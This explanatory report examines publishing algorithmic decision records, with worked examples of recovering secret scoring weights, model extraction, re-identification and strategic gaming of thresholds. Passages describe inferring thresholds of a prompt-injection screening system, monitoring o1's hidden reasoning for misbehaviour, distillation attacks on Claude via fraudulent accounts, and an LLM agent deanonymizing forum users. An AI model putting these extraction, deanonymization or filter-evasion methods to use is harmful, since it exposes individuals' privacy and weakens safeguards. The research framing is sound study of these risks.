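# Publishing AI decision records: accountability, gaming and leakage

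## What a published AI decision record contains and why it is published

Benefit agencies, tax offices and social media platforms use automated systems to decide, or help officials decide, whose claim to check, whose tax return to audit and whose post to take down. A decision record stores the inputs, model version, score, outcome and reasons for one such decision. Since about 2020, a growing number of public bodies and platforms have begun to publish information about their systems. Some put a short description on a government website, some release source code, and a few publish records of individual decisions.

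Scandals did much to prompt the publication of AI decision records. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the algorithm that estimated British pupils' exam grades in 2020 and favoured private schools, and Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which generated false debts. According to the article, secrecy made such cases worse because outsiders could not spot the faults early. Ariane Adam, legal director of the British charity Public Law Project, argues that without transparency nobody can evaluate a system, and that without evaluation nobody can tell whether it works reliably, lawfully or fairly.

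But the same information can also help a dishonest person get past a check, help a rival copy the model, or expose someone's private life. How serious each risk is depends heavily on exactly what the agency publishes.

### A sample record

The record below is invented. A benefits office pays an income-tested allowance, and before each payment a model scores the claim for the risk that the amount is wrong.

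| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 March 2026 |
| Model version | 2.1 |
| Input: changes of bank account in the past year | 2 |
| Input: weeks since the last income report | 8 |
| Score | 72 |
| Threshold | 70 |
| Review trigger | score at or above the threshold |
| Outcome | payment held, claim sent to a caseworker |
| Reasons | two changes of bank account; old income report |
| Human override | yes: caseworker released the payment on 5 March |

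The decision in the record comes from a decision rule, meaning the inputs, weights and threshold that turn a case into an outcome. Version 2.1 adds 20 points for each change of bank account and 4 points for each week since the last income report, so this claim scores 2 × 20 + 8 × 4 = 72. The threshold is the score at which the outcome changes. If the claimant had sent her last income report one week later, the score would have been 68 and the office would have paid without anyone reviewing the claim.

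A review trigger is a condition that sends a case to a human or to a closer check. Here the trigger is the threshold, but an office can also send caseworkers a few randomly chosen low-scoring claims to learn what the model misses.

The office wants to know whether the income on file is true and up to date. Bank changes and old reports are proxies, measurable inputs that stand in for that. In this case the proxies were misleading, and an outsider would find that out from the override in the last row.

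### Four things "publishing" can mean

People who argue about publishing AI decisions often have different documents in mind. There are at least four, and each can be used to check something different.

- A system description is one document for the whole system: what it is for, who runs it, what sort of data goes in, what happens to the people it picks out. It lets an outsider check that the system exists and find out who answers for it.
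- The decision rule is the 20 points, the 4 points and the 70. With it a lawyer can check whether the rule is lawful, for example whether it counts nationality against a claimant, or holds up payments on grounds that the statute does not allow.
- Individual records are rows like the table above, one for each decision, normally without names. They let an outsider look for two claims with the same inputs and different outcomes, and so check whether the office treats like cases alike.
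- Aggregate counts and error rates cover many decisions at once. Suppose the office scored 10,000 claims in March, held 600 and later released 450 of those. Three in four holds were then false alarms, and the public can argue about whether that is acceptable.

An agency can publish one of these four levels without the others. For example, it can publish its error rates and keep the rule secret, or do the reverse. A rule can be lawful but wrong most of the time, or accurate but based on an input that the law forbids. Publishing one level can also reveal another, since a reader with enough individual records may be able to reconstruct the rule. Individual records are the rarest of the four, though the EU now collects platforms' content moderation decisions in a public database.

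### Public algorithm registers

System descriptions are by far the most common form, and governments usually gather them in an algorithm register, a public database with one entry per system. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), and the Netherlands followed with a national one, the Algorithm Register, in 2022. On 5 June 2026, its *Dashboard* (2026) showed 513 affiliated organisations and 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 descriptions eleven months earlier. A typical entry describes a decision tree that the Dutch health inspectorate uses to decide which new care providers to look at first.

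Only 18% of countries require disclosure of government AI systems, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). Disclosure is the weakest indicator in the index.

Britain's scheme is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that the government made compulsory for central departments in February 2024. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) splits the template into a first tier of a few sentences for the general reader and a longer second tier for journalists, campaigners and other public bodies. Officials call each completed template a "record", but this report calls it a system description because each one covers a whole tool and contains no personal information, under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency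 Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024).

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays advances to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. DWP told a parliamentary committee that the National Audit Office had estimated fraud on these advances at around 100,000 claims in 18 months, worth £100m to £150m. DWP's published record, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025), describes a machine learning model that uses live claim data to estimate the probability that each request is fraudulent. The model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them without seeing the score. The referrals also include a control group, and the employee is not told which requests the model referred.

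That is useful to know, particularly for someone whose advance is late. But DWP withheld 17 fields, including the model's version and architecture, the datasets, and how often the department uses the tool. The UK government's example of a completed template, for an imaginary school-places tool, includes a version number (4.1), a yearly count of decisions (about 3,000) and the rough size of the dataset.

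DWP cites section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement, as its reason for withholding information. The UK government lets departments leave out anything they could refuse to release under that Act, but would prefer that they give less detail in a field rather than leave it blank. The ICO (2024), the British information regulator, gave DWP some support in July 2024 when it ruled that the department could withhold details of its anti-fraud models to protect the prevention or detection of crime.

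So an outsider can confirm that the system exists and that a human takes the final decision, at least on DWP's word. The rule stays out of reach. On errors, DWP offers one figure, that the model is "around 3 times more effective" at finding fraud risk than random selection. The figure is hard to use without a base rate. If caseworkers would refuse 2% of randomly chosen requests, then about 6% of the model's picks are bad and 94 in every 100 people it picks out are false alarms. If they would refuse 20%, only 40 in 100 are. (A false alarm costs the claimant a median delay of one day, by DWP's measurement.)

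### Error rates for the same model

DWP has also published aggregate figures. It had earlier withheld its fairness results, saying they would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates", Public Law Project reported. The charity then obtained an internal analysis through a freedom of information request. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In July 2025 the department published *Universal Credit Advances Model - Fairness Assessment* (2025).

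The assessment measures the share of a group's requests that the model marked as high risk, and the share of those marked requests that a caseworker then refused, which DWP counts as correct referrals. Analysts divide each group's share by that of a comparison group and treat a ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable. The model referred applicants aged 16 to 34 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and a larger share of those referrals were correct by DWP's definition. It also referred other age groups more often, but a smaller share of those referrals were correct. Non-UK nationals were referred more often too, but caseworkers did not refuse a larger share of their marked requests. DWP found "minimal concerns" of discrimination but still promised to retrain the model.

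The nationality result is less damning than it may sound, since a well-calibrated model would produce the same pattern if fraudulent requests were more common among non-UK nationals. It does mean that, per head, more honest non-UK nationals were checked. Two gaps matter more than this result. The assessment treats a caseworker's refusal as correct, which hides any mistakes caseworkers make. Age was also the only protected characteristic DWP could test, because too few of the people the model selected had answered its equality questions. Because the version number is withheld, readers also cannot tell whether the December description covers the model DWP assessed in July or a retrained one.

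The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which looks after the rights of EU citizens in Britain, visited DWP and saw classified material. It reported in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. This is compatible with the disparity in referrals, because other inputs can correlate with nationality and send more foreigners to a caseworker even if the rule doesn't include nationality. A short British address history might be one such input, though this is a guess because the real inputs are secret. An outside reviewer would therefore need both the rule and the referral figures to learn whether the rule includes nationality and whether it produces a disparity.

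### How far registers deliver

An entry in a register shows that the agency admits to having a system, but a missing entry is only weak evidence that no system exists. The early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontentious uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing, according to research that Peljto and colleagues review. The EU's coming database of high-risk systems will keep entries on law enforcement, migration and border control in a section closed to the public.

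Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 entries from registers and catalogues around the world, including 3,611 from the United States, 1,507 from the Netherlands and 133 from Britain. They could match only 9 of the 168 Dutch entries in a separate Europe-wide catalogue to the Dutch national register. They warn that differences in naming will have hidden some matches, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

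They also found that almost every register has fields for a system's name and owner, but very few have fields for risks, legal basis, outside evaluation or appeals. By their count only the American inventory covers appeals, but Britain's template also has a field for appeals and another for risks, and DWP filled in both. The general finding still holds. The American inventory has 21 of the 23 fields they looked for, but on average agencies completed about 55% of them.

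Evidence collected by Peljto and colleagues suggests that registers do little to help outsiders hold agencies to account. Dutch watchdogs told the researcher Nieuwenhuizen that the entries were of limited use, and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. But her study also found that filling in the form made civil servants ask whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was, which she calls a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". The UK government hopes for a similar benefit that doesn't depend on the public reading the register, namely that senior officials will understand the tools they are responsible for.

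### Three risks and the people behind them

Gaming means changing the inputs to get a better outcome without changing the fact the decision is meant to track. It is easy to confuse with honest compliance. Suppose the invented benefits office publishes its rule, and a claimant who used to report her income every two months starts reporting it every month. Her score falls, rightly, because the office now has her true current income. A fraudster who reads the same rule starts sending the same false figure every month, and his score falls by the same amount. The model's scores do not distinguish the two cases, and a statistician who sees only that scores dropped after publication cannot distinguish them either.

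Some behaviour doesn't fit clearly into either category. An honest claimant might put off switching banks to stay under 70. This meets the definition of gaming because it changes her input without changing her income, but the office loses nothing and may avoid a pointless check.

Publication can also expose a model's weaknesses. Anyone who reads version 2.1 can see that a brand-new claim, with no change of bank account and an income report from the same week, scores 0 however false the income is. An ordinary claimant with one claim has little reason to study the rule this closely, but an organised fraudster may have hundreds and can submit a few to see which get through. Competitors may want to rebuild a supplier's model from its inputs and outputs, which is known as model extraction.

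The UK government accepts that too much technical detail could help people evade a fraud check, and advises particular care when describing a system's design and data. It is less willing to accept secrecy as a defence against hackers, arguing that if the limited information in its template is enough to endanger a system, the system very likely has vulnerabilities that need fixing anyway. On trade secrets, it expects companies that sell such tools to public bodies to be comfortable with this level of disclosure.

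The risk of leaking personal or confidential data comes mainly from individual records, and the person who uncovers the data may simply be curious rather than a fraudster or rival. The sample record doesn't name the claimant, but a former partner who knows that she changed banks twice last year and that her money didn't arrive on 3 March could pick out her record and learn how overdue her income report was. Linking a nameless record to a person in this way is called re-identification.

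## What outsiders can work out from published records

Individual records can reveal an unpublished decision rule. Each record that includes a score gives the reader one equation, and with enough equations the reader can solve for the rule's weights.

### Solving for the weights and the threshold

Suppose an office keeps its scoring rule secret, but outsiders guess that it is a weighted sum of two inputs, x1 and x2, plus a constant: score = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b. The weights are w1 and w2, and every case starts with the same b points. The office publishes three records.

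| x1 | x2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 31 |
| 1 | 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 3 | 41 |

Cases (2,1) and (1,1) differ by one in x1 and by 7 points in score, so w1 = 7. Cases (2,1) and (2,3) differ by two in x2 and by 10 points, so w2 = 5. Putting both weights into case (2,1) gives 31 = 14 + 5 + b, so b = 12.

The outcomes then narrow down the threshold. If the highest score that the office left alone is 36 and the lowest it flagged for a check is 38, the threshold lies somewhere between them. With whole-number scores, the only open question is what happens at 37, and a record with inputs (0,5) would settle it. (The sample record spares the reader this work by printing its threshold.)

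A rule with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so it takes at least d + 1 records to work them out. The inputs also have to vary independently, since cases (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) would reveal only the sum of the two weights. Any further record tests the answer. Case (3,2) should score 43, so if the office publishes a score of 50 for it, either the rule is not a simple sum or the office uses an input that it has not disclosed. That information is as useful to a lawyer looking for an unlawful input as it is to a fraudster.

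### Records that give less away

If the office publishes outcomes without scores, many different sets of weights fit the records, but a reader can still predict some cases. If the office flagged (2,3) but cleared (2,1), it must also flag (2,5). A linear rule that clears two cases also clears every case on the straight line between them, so a rule that cleared both (2,1) and (2,5) would have cleared (2,3) too. These two decisions don't determine whether the office would flag (3,1).

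Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) developed this reasoning into a general method in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*. The method takes any collection of yes/no decisions from a linear rule and identifies every other case whose outcome those decisions determine. This is close to the situation of someone reading a public database, who can't choose which cases it contains.

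Banding an input, meaning publishing a range instead of the exact value, also makes the answer less precise. If the office gives x2 only as "1–2" or "3–4", the 10-point gap between (2,1) and (2,3) could come from a change of one, two or three in x2, so w2 could be 10, 5 or 3⅓. More records would narrow the possibilities.

Readers can infer the wrong rule from published records when the real rule is nonlinear. If the office added 10 extra points whenever both inputs were above 2, all three records in the table would still fit the simple sum, and nobody would notice the extra points until a case like (3,3) appeared.

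Hiding the scores made it harder to identify the mechanism behind a model's output in *TUPLE-Bench* (2026), which tested nine models. An attacker had to tell which of two hidden mechanisms lay behind each output, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. An attacker who saw only the model's choice was right 51% to 58% of the time, and one who saw the model's full probabilities was right 62.5% to 78% of the time.

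*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) uses released scores to work out which threshold a system actually used. The system screens text for hidden instructions that could hijack an AI model. Its released code contained four candidate values for the threshold at which text goes to review. Adjustments in the code leave some scores at fixed distances from that threshold. In the released data, 158 records scored exactly 0.31 and 88 scored 0.34, which fits a threshold of 0.36 and none of the other candidates.

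Outsiders could not work out the threshold for blocking text outright, because the system bases its decisions on a combined score and the records included only one component of it. Of the 1,552 records that gave "below the review threshold" as the reason, 1,030 had a logged score of 0.36 or more. Leaving out the combined score kept the blocking threshold secret, but it also prevented outsiders from checking whether the system had followed its own rule.

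### Model extraction experiments

Most research on model extraction assumes an attacker who can send the model inputs of their choice, known as queries, and read the outputs. Such an attacker is stronger than someone who can only read a database.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained their own models on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML, then rebuilt them by sending queries. One target was logistic regression, a common method that passes a weighted sum through a fixed curve to get a probability. Anyone who sees the probability can undo the curve, which leaves the same kind of equation as in the table above. Copying their test models of this type took 41 queries on average. On the two live services, 650 to 4,013 queries produced copies that agreed with the original on every input tested. A small neural network with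 2,225 unknown numbers took about 11,000 queries to copy with over 99.9% agreement.

When a model returned only its predicted class, Tramèr and colleagues could still match it on more than 99% of possible inputs, but sometimes needed 100 times as many queries.

Exact recovery from outcomes alone is far harder. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) rebuilt small trained image classifiers using only their class labels. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random test inputs. The attack took about 5 billion queries for networks with four hidden layers and about 100 billion for networks with six. It assumed that the attacker knew the network's layout and could submit any input. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), by the same three researchers, had shown that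 a necessary step can become exponentially harder as networks get deeper.

If an office published only inputs and outcomes from a neural network, outsiders would therefore be unlikely to reconstruct the exact model. A rough copy is much easier to make, and may be all that someone trying to get past a check needs. However, *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, warns that a copy of a decision tree can match the original on ordinary cases and still miss branches that no ordinary case reaches.

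### How much explanations reveal

Agencies often have to give reasons as well as outcomes, and some kinds of explanation reveal much more than others.

A gradient lists how much the score would move for a small change in each input. For the invented rule it is (7,5) in every case, so a single explanation reveals both weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, measured how much gradients help in copying image classifiers. Copying the simplest classifier took one query with a gradient, compared with 784 ordinary queries. For a more complex network, a copy with 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. The reduction was smaller, about tenfold, for the largest networks they tried.

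A counterfactual explanation tells someone the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. Suppose the invented office's threshold is 38 and a claimant has inputs (1,1). The nearest point at which the office would flag her is roughly (2.32, 1.95). The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the two changes, 1.32 and 0.95, are in the same 7 to 5 ratio as the weights. Otto and colleagues prove that one such counterfactual is enough to predict every decision of a linear rule, however many inputs it has. If the office measures distance differently, for example by adding up the changes, an attacker may need as many counterfactuals as there are inputs, plus one. The proof assumes that inputs can take any value. A claimant learns much less if she hears only that one fewer change of bank account would have helped.

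Attackers can also copy decision trees. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, used counterfactuals to find the points where a tree splits its cases, and built copies that provably give the same answer as the original for every input. Their method also works on random forests, which combine many trees. For single trees, it needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the 2016 method of Tramèr and colleagues. But the attacker must be able to get the nearest counterfactual within a region they specify, and Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUTPURSE* that real services rarely offer this.

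The reasons field of a decision record usually holds only a short list of the inputs that mattered most. Magara and colleagues tested whether such rankings help an attacker choose queries to copy a model, using two popular explanation tools, SHAP and LIME, on six datasets and five types of model. The rankings gave no systematic advantage over picking inputs at random. LIME also reports cut-off values for each input, and these made the copies up to 41 percentage points more faithful. However, the cut-offs describe the spread of the background data, not the model, so an attacker with similar data could calculate them without LIME.

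These results cover only the two tools' default settings, but they suggest that an agency that already publishes scores gives up little extra secrecy by naming the main reasons for a decision.

### Leaks about people

Each field added to a record makes people easier to re-identify. Published records on 30,000 welfare recipients might give birth year, sex and district. With 40 birth years, 2 sexes and 14 districts, and people spread evenly, each combination would cover about 27 people. Adding a household field with five values would cut that to about five, and adding a language field with ten values would cut it to less than one. Real people are not spread evenly, so those with unusual characteristics can be identified from fewer fields.

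*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known results on identifying people from a few details. Zip code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population, and four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset.

Free text used to be safer because a skilled investigator needed hours to match it to a person. Lermen and colleagues summarised the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users, or 67%, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. All of these users had linked to their real identities on their profiles, so they were probably easier to find than most people.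 The researchers also tried the agent on redacted interviews with 33 scientists, and judged that it had identified nine.

Someone could use the same method to trace a claimant from a caseworker's note in a published decision record. Each attempt costs a few dollars, so one person could work through a whole database, and an agency can no longer assume that nobody would bother to trace an ordinary claimant.

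A model can also leak information about the people whose data the agency used to train it. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person was in the training data. Models often give more confident scores for cases they were trained on, so an unusually confident score is a clue. Magara and colleagues cite research showing that explanations can make the attack more effective. A welfare fraud model is typically trained on data about people whom the agency has investigated, so membership can reveal that someone was once under suspicion.

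Some attacks recover a model's training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face recognition model and used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in the original model's training data.

### The Rotterdam files

Rotterdam deliberately released a lot of information about its welfare fraud model, and accidentally released more. From 2017 to 2021, the city used this machine learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an investigation of the model in 2023. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance, and combined 500 decision trees to produce a score between 0 and 1.

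The reporters had sent freedom of information requests to governments across Europe, and Rotterdam gave them more than any other agency did. It first released the source code it had used to train the model, a list of the inputs with their relative importance, its performance evaluations and its handbook for data scientists. Over the following year it added descriptions of the inputs and then the trained model file.

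Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent charts showing how the values of each input were distributed. The reporters found real rows of training data in the code of the web page that held the charts. The city confirmed the mistake, said that "this should not have happened" and reported it to its privacy officer. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) also says that officials included the data unknowingly. An article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund says more loosely that the city "handed over" the training data along with the model.

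The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but they covered people the city had previously investigated, and one input was the number of days a person had lived at their address. A neighbour who knew someone's move-in date, age and family situation might well have identified their row. The reporters moved the data to secure storage, restricted access to it and decided to delete it after publication.

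Anyone with the model file can enter a case and read the score, so nobody needs to extract anything. The reporters made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. Similar tests on the other inputs showed that the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people with poor Dutch, among others. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud.

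Lighthouse Reports could not check whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others, because Rotterdam withheld data on which high-scoring people had committed fraud. Releasing the model probably carried little risk of gaming, since the city had put it on hold in 2021 and gave the reporters its 2020 version.

### Withheld reasoning text

Developers of large language models face a similar choice about how much to show. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This text is the closest thing they produce to the reasons field of a decision record, but users often see only a summary of it.

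OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users when it released the model in September 2024, and gave competitive advantage as one reason. It also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It argued that this would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning presentable, but without that training the reasoning could include text that OpenAI would not want users to see. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages.

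The competitive worry is mainly about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reasoning text is particularly useful for this because the weaker model can learn from each step as well as from the final answer. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic said that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

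Anthropic accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate way for developers to make cheaper versions of their own models, but objects that these companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic has a commercial stake in the dispute and also uses the episode to argue for US export controls on chips. It identified the companies itself, mostly from account metadata and IP addresses, and industry partners corroborated some of the identifications.

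Hiding a model's reasoning only partly protects it from being copied, because its answers are useful for copying too. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared ways of copying a language model using 1,000 queries. One method kept only the answer from each response. Its copy solved tasks nearly as well as the best copy, although its outputs resembled the original model's the least.

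Suppose a benefits office used a language model to decide which payments to hold. The model's raw reasoning might show it counting a claimant's foreign surname against her, while the summary mentioned only an old income report. Someone who could read only the summary would miss the problem and have to rely on the developer to find it. Raw reasoning can also omit what drove the model's answer, but a summary can leave out more that matters. Outsiders who can submit their own cases could still run the test that the reporters used in Rotterdam, changing only the surname and checking whether the decision changes.

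## When knowing the rule lets people game it

Working out a decision rule helps a claimant only if she can act on it. Many organisations assume that she can. The FBI has resisted describing its phone-tracking devices in court because suspects might develop countermeasures. New York's police objected to releasing data that would have shown where and how often officers stop people on the street. Credit scoring companies argue that borrowers who knew the formula could game it and make it less accurate.

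Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, collect these examples and argue that the danger is real but narrow. They point out that people who warn of gaming rarely weigh its harm against the benefits of disclosure.

### Three tests for the risk of gaming

Law professors Cofone and Strandburg argue that publishing a rule does damage only if the proxy it uses tracks only loosely what the decision maker wants to know, people can change that proxy easily enough to make the effort worthwhile, and the change leads to a wrong decision.

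Suppose an algorithm flags airline passengers who pay cash on the day of travel, because drug smugglers often do. Smugglers who learn this could book two weeks ahead with a credit card. If paying cash at the last minute was only a habit, they will switch and the police will lose a useful clue. But if smugglers get their orders at short notice and use cash to avoid leaving a trail, switching would disrupt their business, so many won't. This is why a proxy closely tied to the conduct it is meant to detect is usually hard to game.

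Some inputs can't be altered. An employer hiring shelf stackers might use an algorithm that prefers tall applicants. A woman who is five foot one can't make herself taller after reading the rule, but she can point out that short people are better at stacking the lower shelves.

Other changes are deliberate but harmless. A borrower who learns that late payments hurt her credit score may start paying on time, which lowers her risk of default as well as raising her score. Cofone and Strandburg also argue that fooling an algorithm can sometimes correct its mistakes. In their example, a parole board cares about violent crime but uses an algorithm that predicts rearrest for any offence. A prisoner who is likely to be rearrested only for drugs hides her addiction, and the board releases her, which is the outcome it would have wanted. They accept that this part of their argument is more controversial.

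The tests give mixed results for the invented benefits office, which adds 20 points for each change of bank account and 4 for each week since the last income report. Publishing the 20 points is risky because a change of bank is weak evidence of a false claim and a fraudster can easily put one off. Publishing the 4 points could lead to more honest income reports or more repeated false ones, and the office can't tell from the rule alone which effect would be larger.

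*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field (Podimata, 2025), explains that designing a rule that encourages real improvement and discourages gaming amounts to working out which inputs cause the outcome and which only correlate with it. Fraud models often rely on correlations alone.

### What an agency could publish anyway

Some facts about a system don't help people game it. A prisoner can't change the parole board's choice to predict rearrest, so Cofone and Strandburg think the board should normally disclose it. The public could then argue about whether rearrest is a fair measure, given that the police arrest some groups more readily than others. DWP disclosed a similar choice when it explained what its fairness assessment counts as a correct referral.

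Cofone and Strandburg would also often let agencies publish the list of inputs but withhold the weights. This protects less if the agency also publishes individual records with scores, because readers can use them to work out the weights.

Cofone and Strandburg also argue that machine learning models are hard to game because they combine many inputs in complicated ways, so a person would have to change several things at once. This probably protects a model against an ordinary claimant, but less well against someone who has a copy of it and can use a computer to search for the easiest combination of changes. They also note two ways in which algorithms are more vulnerable than people. A judge who notices that every defendant now wears a suit will stop giving weight to suits, but an algorithm will keep applying the same rule until somebody changes it. One algorithm may also replace hundreds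 of human decision makers, so the same trick will work wherever the algorithm is used.

They consider outright falsification a minor problem, because decision makers can rely on data from third parties. That argument applies less well to benefits, where claimants supply much of the information.

They are also suspicious of agencies' motives, because an agency with loose proxies has both the most to fear from gaming and the most to hide. If officials say that anyone who knew their rule could beat it, they are partly admitting that the rule is weak, and improving the proxies might be a better remedy than secrecy.

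### Moves and counter-moves

In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) treat gaming as a normal part of any system that judges people by proxies. People can avoid the check, as drivers do when they learn where the police are testing for alcohol. They can change their conduct or falsify the data. They can also obfuscate. For example, a drug ring might send many innocent travellers who fit the profile of smugglers, so that customs officers waste time on them.

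Designers can respond to gaming by collecting more data, making the model more complex, changing it frequently or switching to inputs that people find hard to alter. They can also reveal less about how it works, but the alternatives to secrecy have drawbacks. Collecting more data means more surveillance, inputs that people can't change include age and place of birth, and a rule that changes every month is hard for an honest person to follow. A law that forces an agency to publish its rule may push it towards these alternatives.

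Bambauer and Zarsky see some good in gaming because it gives people some control over how others judge them, though it usually makes decisions less accurate and uses up time and money on both sides. It also favours those who are willing and able to do it. If one claimant studies the rule and her neighbour doesn't, the neighbour is more likely to have her payment held even when both are equally honest.

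Cofone and Strandburg reply that avoidance and obfuscation are rarely practical outside law enforcement, since people who want a loan or a job submit to the decision voluntarily. That leaves changes of conduct as the main worry. Neither article establishes how often people game a published rule. Bambauer and Zarsky aim to classify gaming tactics, and Cofone and Strandburg leave the assessment of particular systems to others.

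### Strategic classification with numbers

Computer scientists study the same contest mathematically as strategic classification, which covers decision rules whose subjects change their inputs in response to the rule. Moritz Hardt and three co-authors set out the standard model in *Strategic Classification* (2016). The decision maker first publishes a rule f. A person with inputs x then picks new inputs x′ to maximise f(x′) − c(x, x′), the value of the outcome minus the cost of the change. The decision maker anticipates this and chooses f so that as few people as possible get the wrong outcome.

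The standard model assumes that everyone knows the rule and calculates their best response to it, and that the decision maker knows how much money or effort people need to change their inputs. It also assumes that these changes never affect whether a person is qualified, so it counts every change as gaming.

Suppose an office scores applicants from 0 to 100, with equal numbers at every score. Those who originally score 50 or above are qualified. Each applicant can raise her score by any amount under 10 points. She will do so if she expects it to get her accepted, but only by as much as she thinks she needs.

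If the office publishes a threshold of 50, unqualified people at 40 to 50 raise their scores to 50 and pass, so one decision in ten is wrong. If it publishes a threshold of 60, qualified people at 50 to 60 can raise their scores enough to pass, but the unqualified people can't. The office then decides every case correctly, apart from a negligible share right at 50.

But the people at 50 to 60 have to make an effort, averaging 5 points each, to get something they already deserved. They are a fifth of the qualified, so the average over all qualified people is 1 point. This is the social burden, the average effort qualified people must make to be sure of acceptance. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) takes the measure from earlier work. A public threshold of 50 has a social burden of zero.

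Now suppose the office keeps the threshold of 60 secret and people guess it is 55. Those who score 45 to 55 raise their scores to 55 and fail. Those who score 55 to 60 think they are safe, so they do nothing and also fail. As a result, every qualified person who started between 50 and 60 fails.

| Threshold | What people believe | Wrong decisions | Who makes an effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, public | 50 | 10%: unqualified at 40–50 pass | people at 40–50 |
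| 60, public | 60 | none | people at 50–60 |
| 60, secret | 55 | 10%: qualified at 50–60 fail | people at 45–55, in vain |
| 60, secret | 65 | 5%: qualified at 50–55 fail | people at 55–65 |
| 50, secret | no idea | none | nobody |
| 50, secret | 55 | 5%: unqualified at 45–50 pass | people at 45–55 |

Secrecy works best in the fifth row. Nobody can guess the threshold of 50, so nobody tries to reach it, and every decision is right with no burden on anyone. If the threshold leaks, the result is the same as in the first row, where one decision in ten is wrong. As the previous section showed, a few published records with scores and outcomes may be enough to reveal a threshold. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) quotes Hardt and his co-authors making the same objection: "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem". It also describes a German campaign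 that asked people to donate their data so that volunteers could reverse-engineer the country's secret SCHUFA credit score.

### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues introduced the term "price of opacity" for the error rate when a rule is secret minus the error rate when the same rule is public. If the threshold is 60 and people guess 55, the price of opacity is 10 − 0 = 10 percentage points. If the threshold is 50 and nobody can guess it, the price is 0 − 10 = −10 points, so the office makes fewer errors by keeping the rule secret.

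A good guess may not help much. If people believe the secret threshold is 59 when it is really 60, those who raise their scores stop at 59, and everyone at 50 to 60 still fails. The guess is wrong for only 1% of scores but leads to wrong decisions about 10% of people. A guess of 61, also one point out, leads to wrong decisions about only 1% of people. Ghalme and colleagues prove that small mistakes can grow this way because people who change their inputs gather at the boundary, where a guess is most likely to be wrong. Many people would probably aim a little higher to be safe, which would reduce the effect.

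Ghalme and colleagues also show that secrecy must increase errors if the share of people whose outcome depends on whether the rule is public or secret is more than twice the public rule's error rate. Secrecy can correct a decision only where the public rule would have got it wrong, so the corrections can't exceed that error rate. The remaining changes must be new mistakes, and they outnumber the corrections.

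With a secret cutoff of 60 and a guess of 55, hiding the rule changes the outcome for 10% of people and the public rule makes no errors, so the condition holds. With a secret cutoff of 50 that nobody can guess, hiding the rule again changes the outcome for 10%, but the public rule's error rate is also 10%. Because 10% is less than twice that error rate, the condition gives no guarantee, and hiding the rule reduces errors in this case.

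In this model, secrecy changes the outcome only for people who would pass under a public rule but fail under a secret one. Hiding a rule therefore helps if most of these people are cheats, but hurts if most are honest people who would have known what to do if the rule were public.

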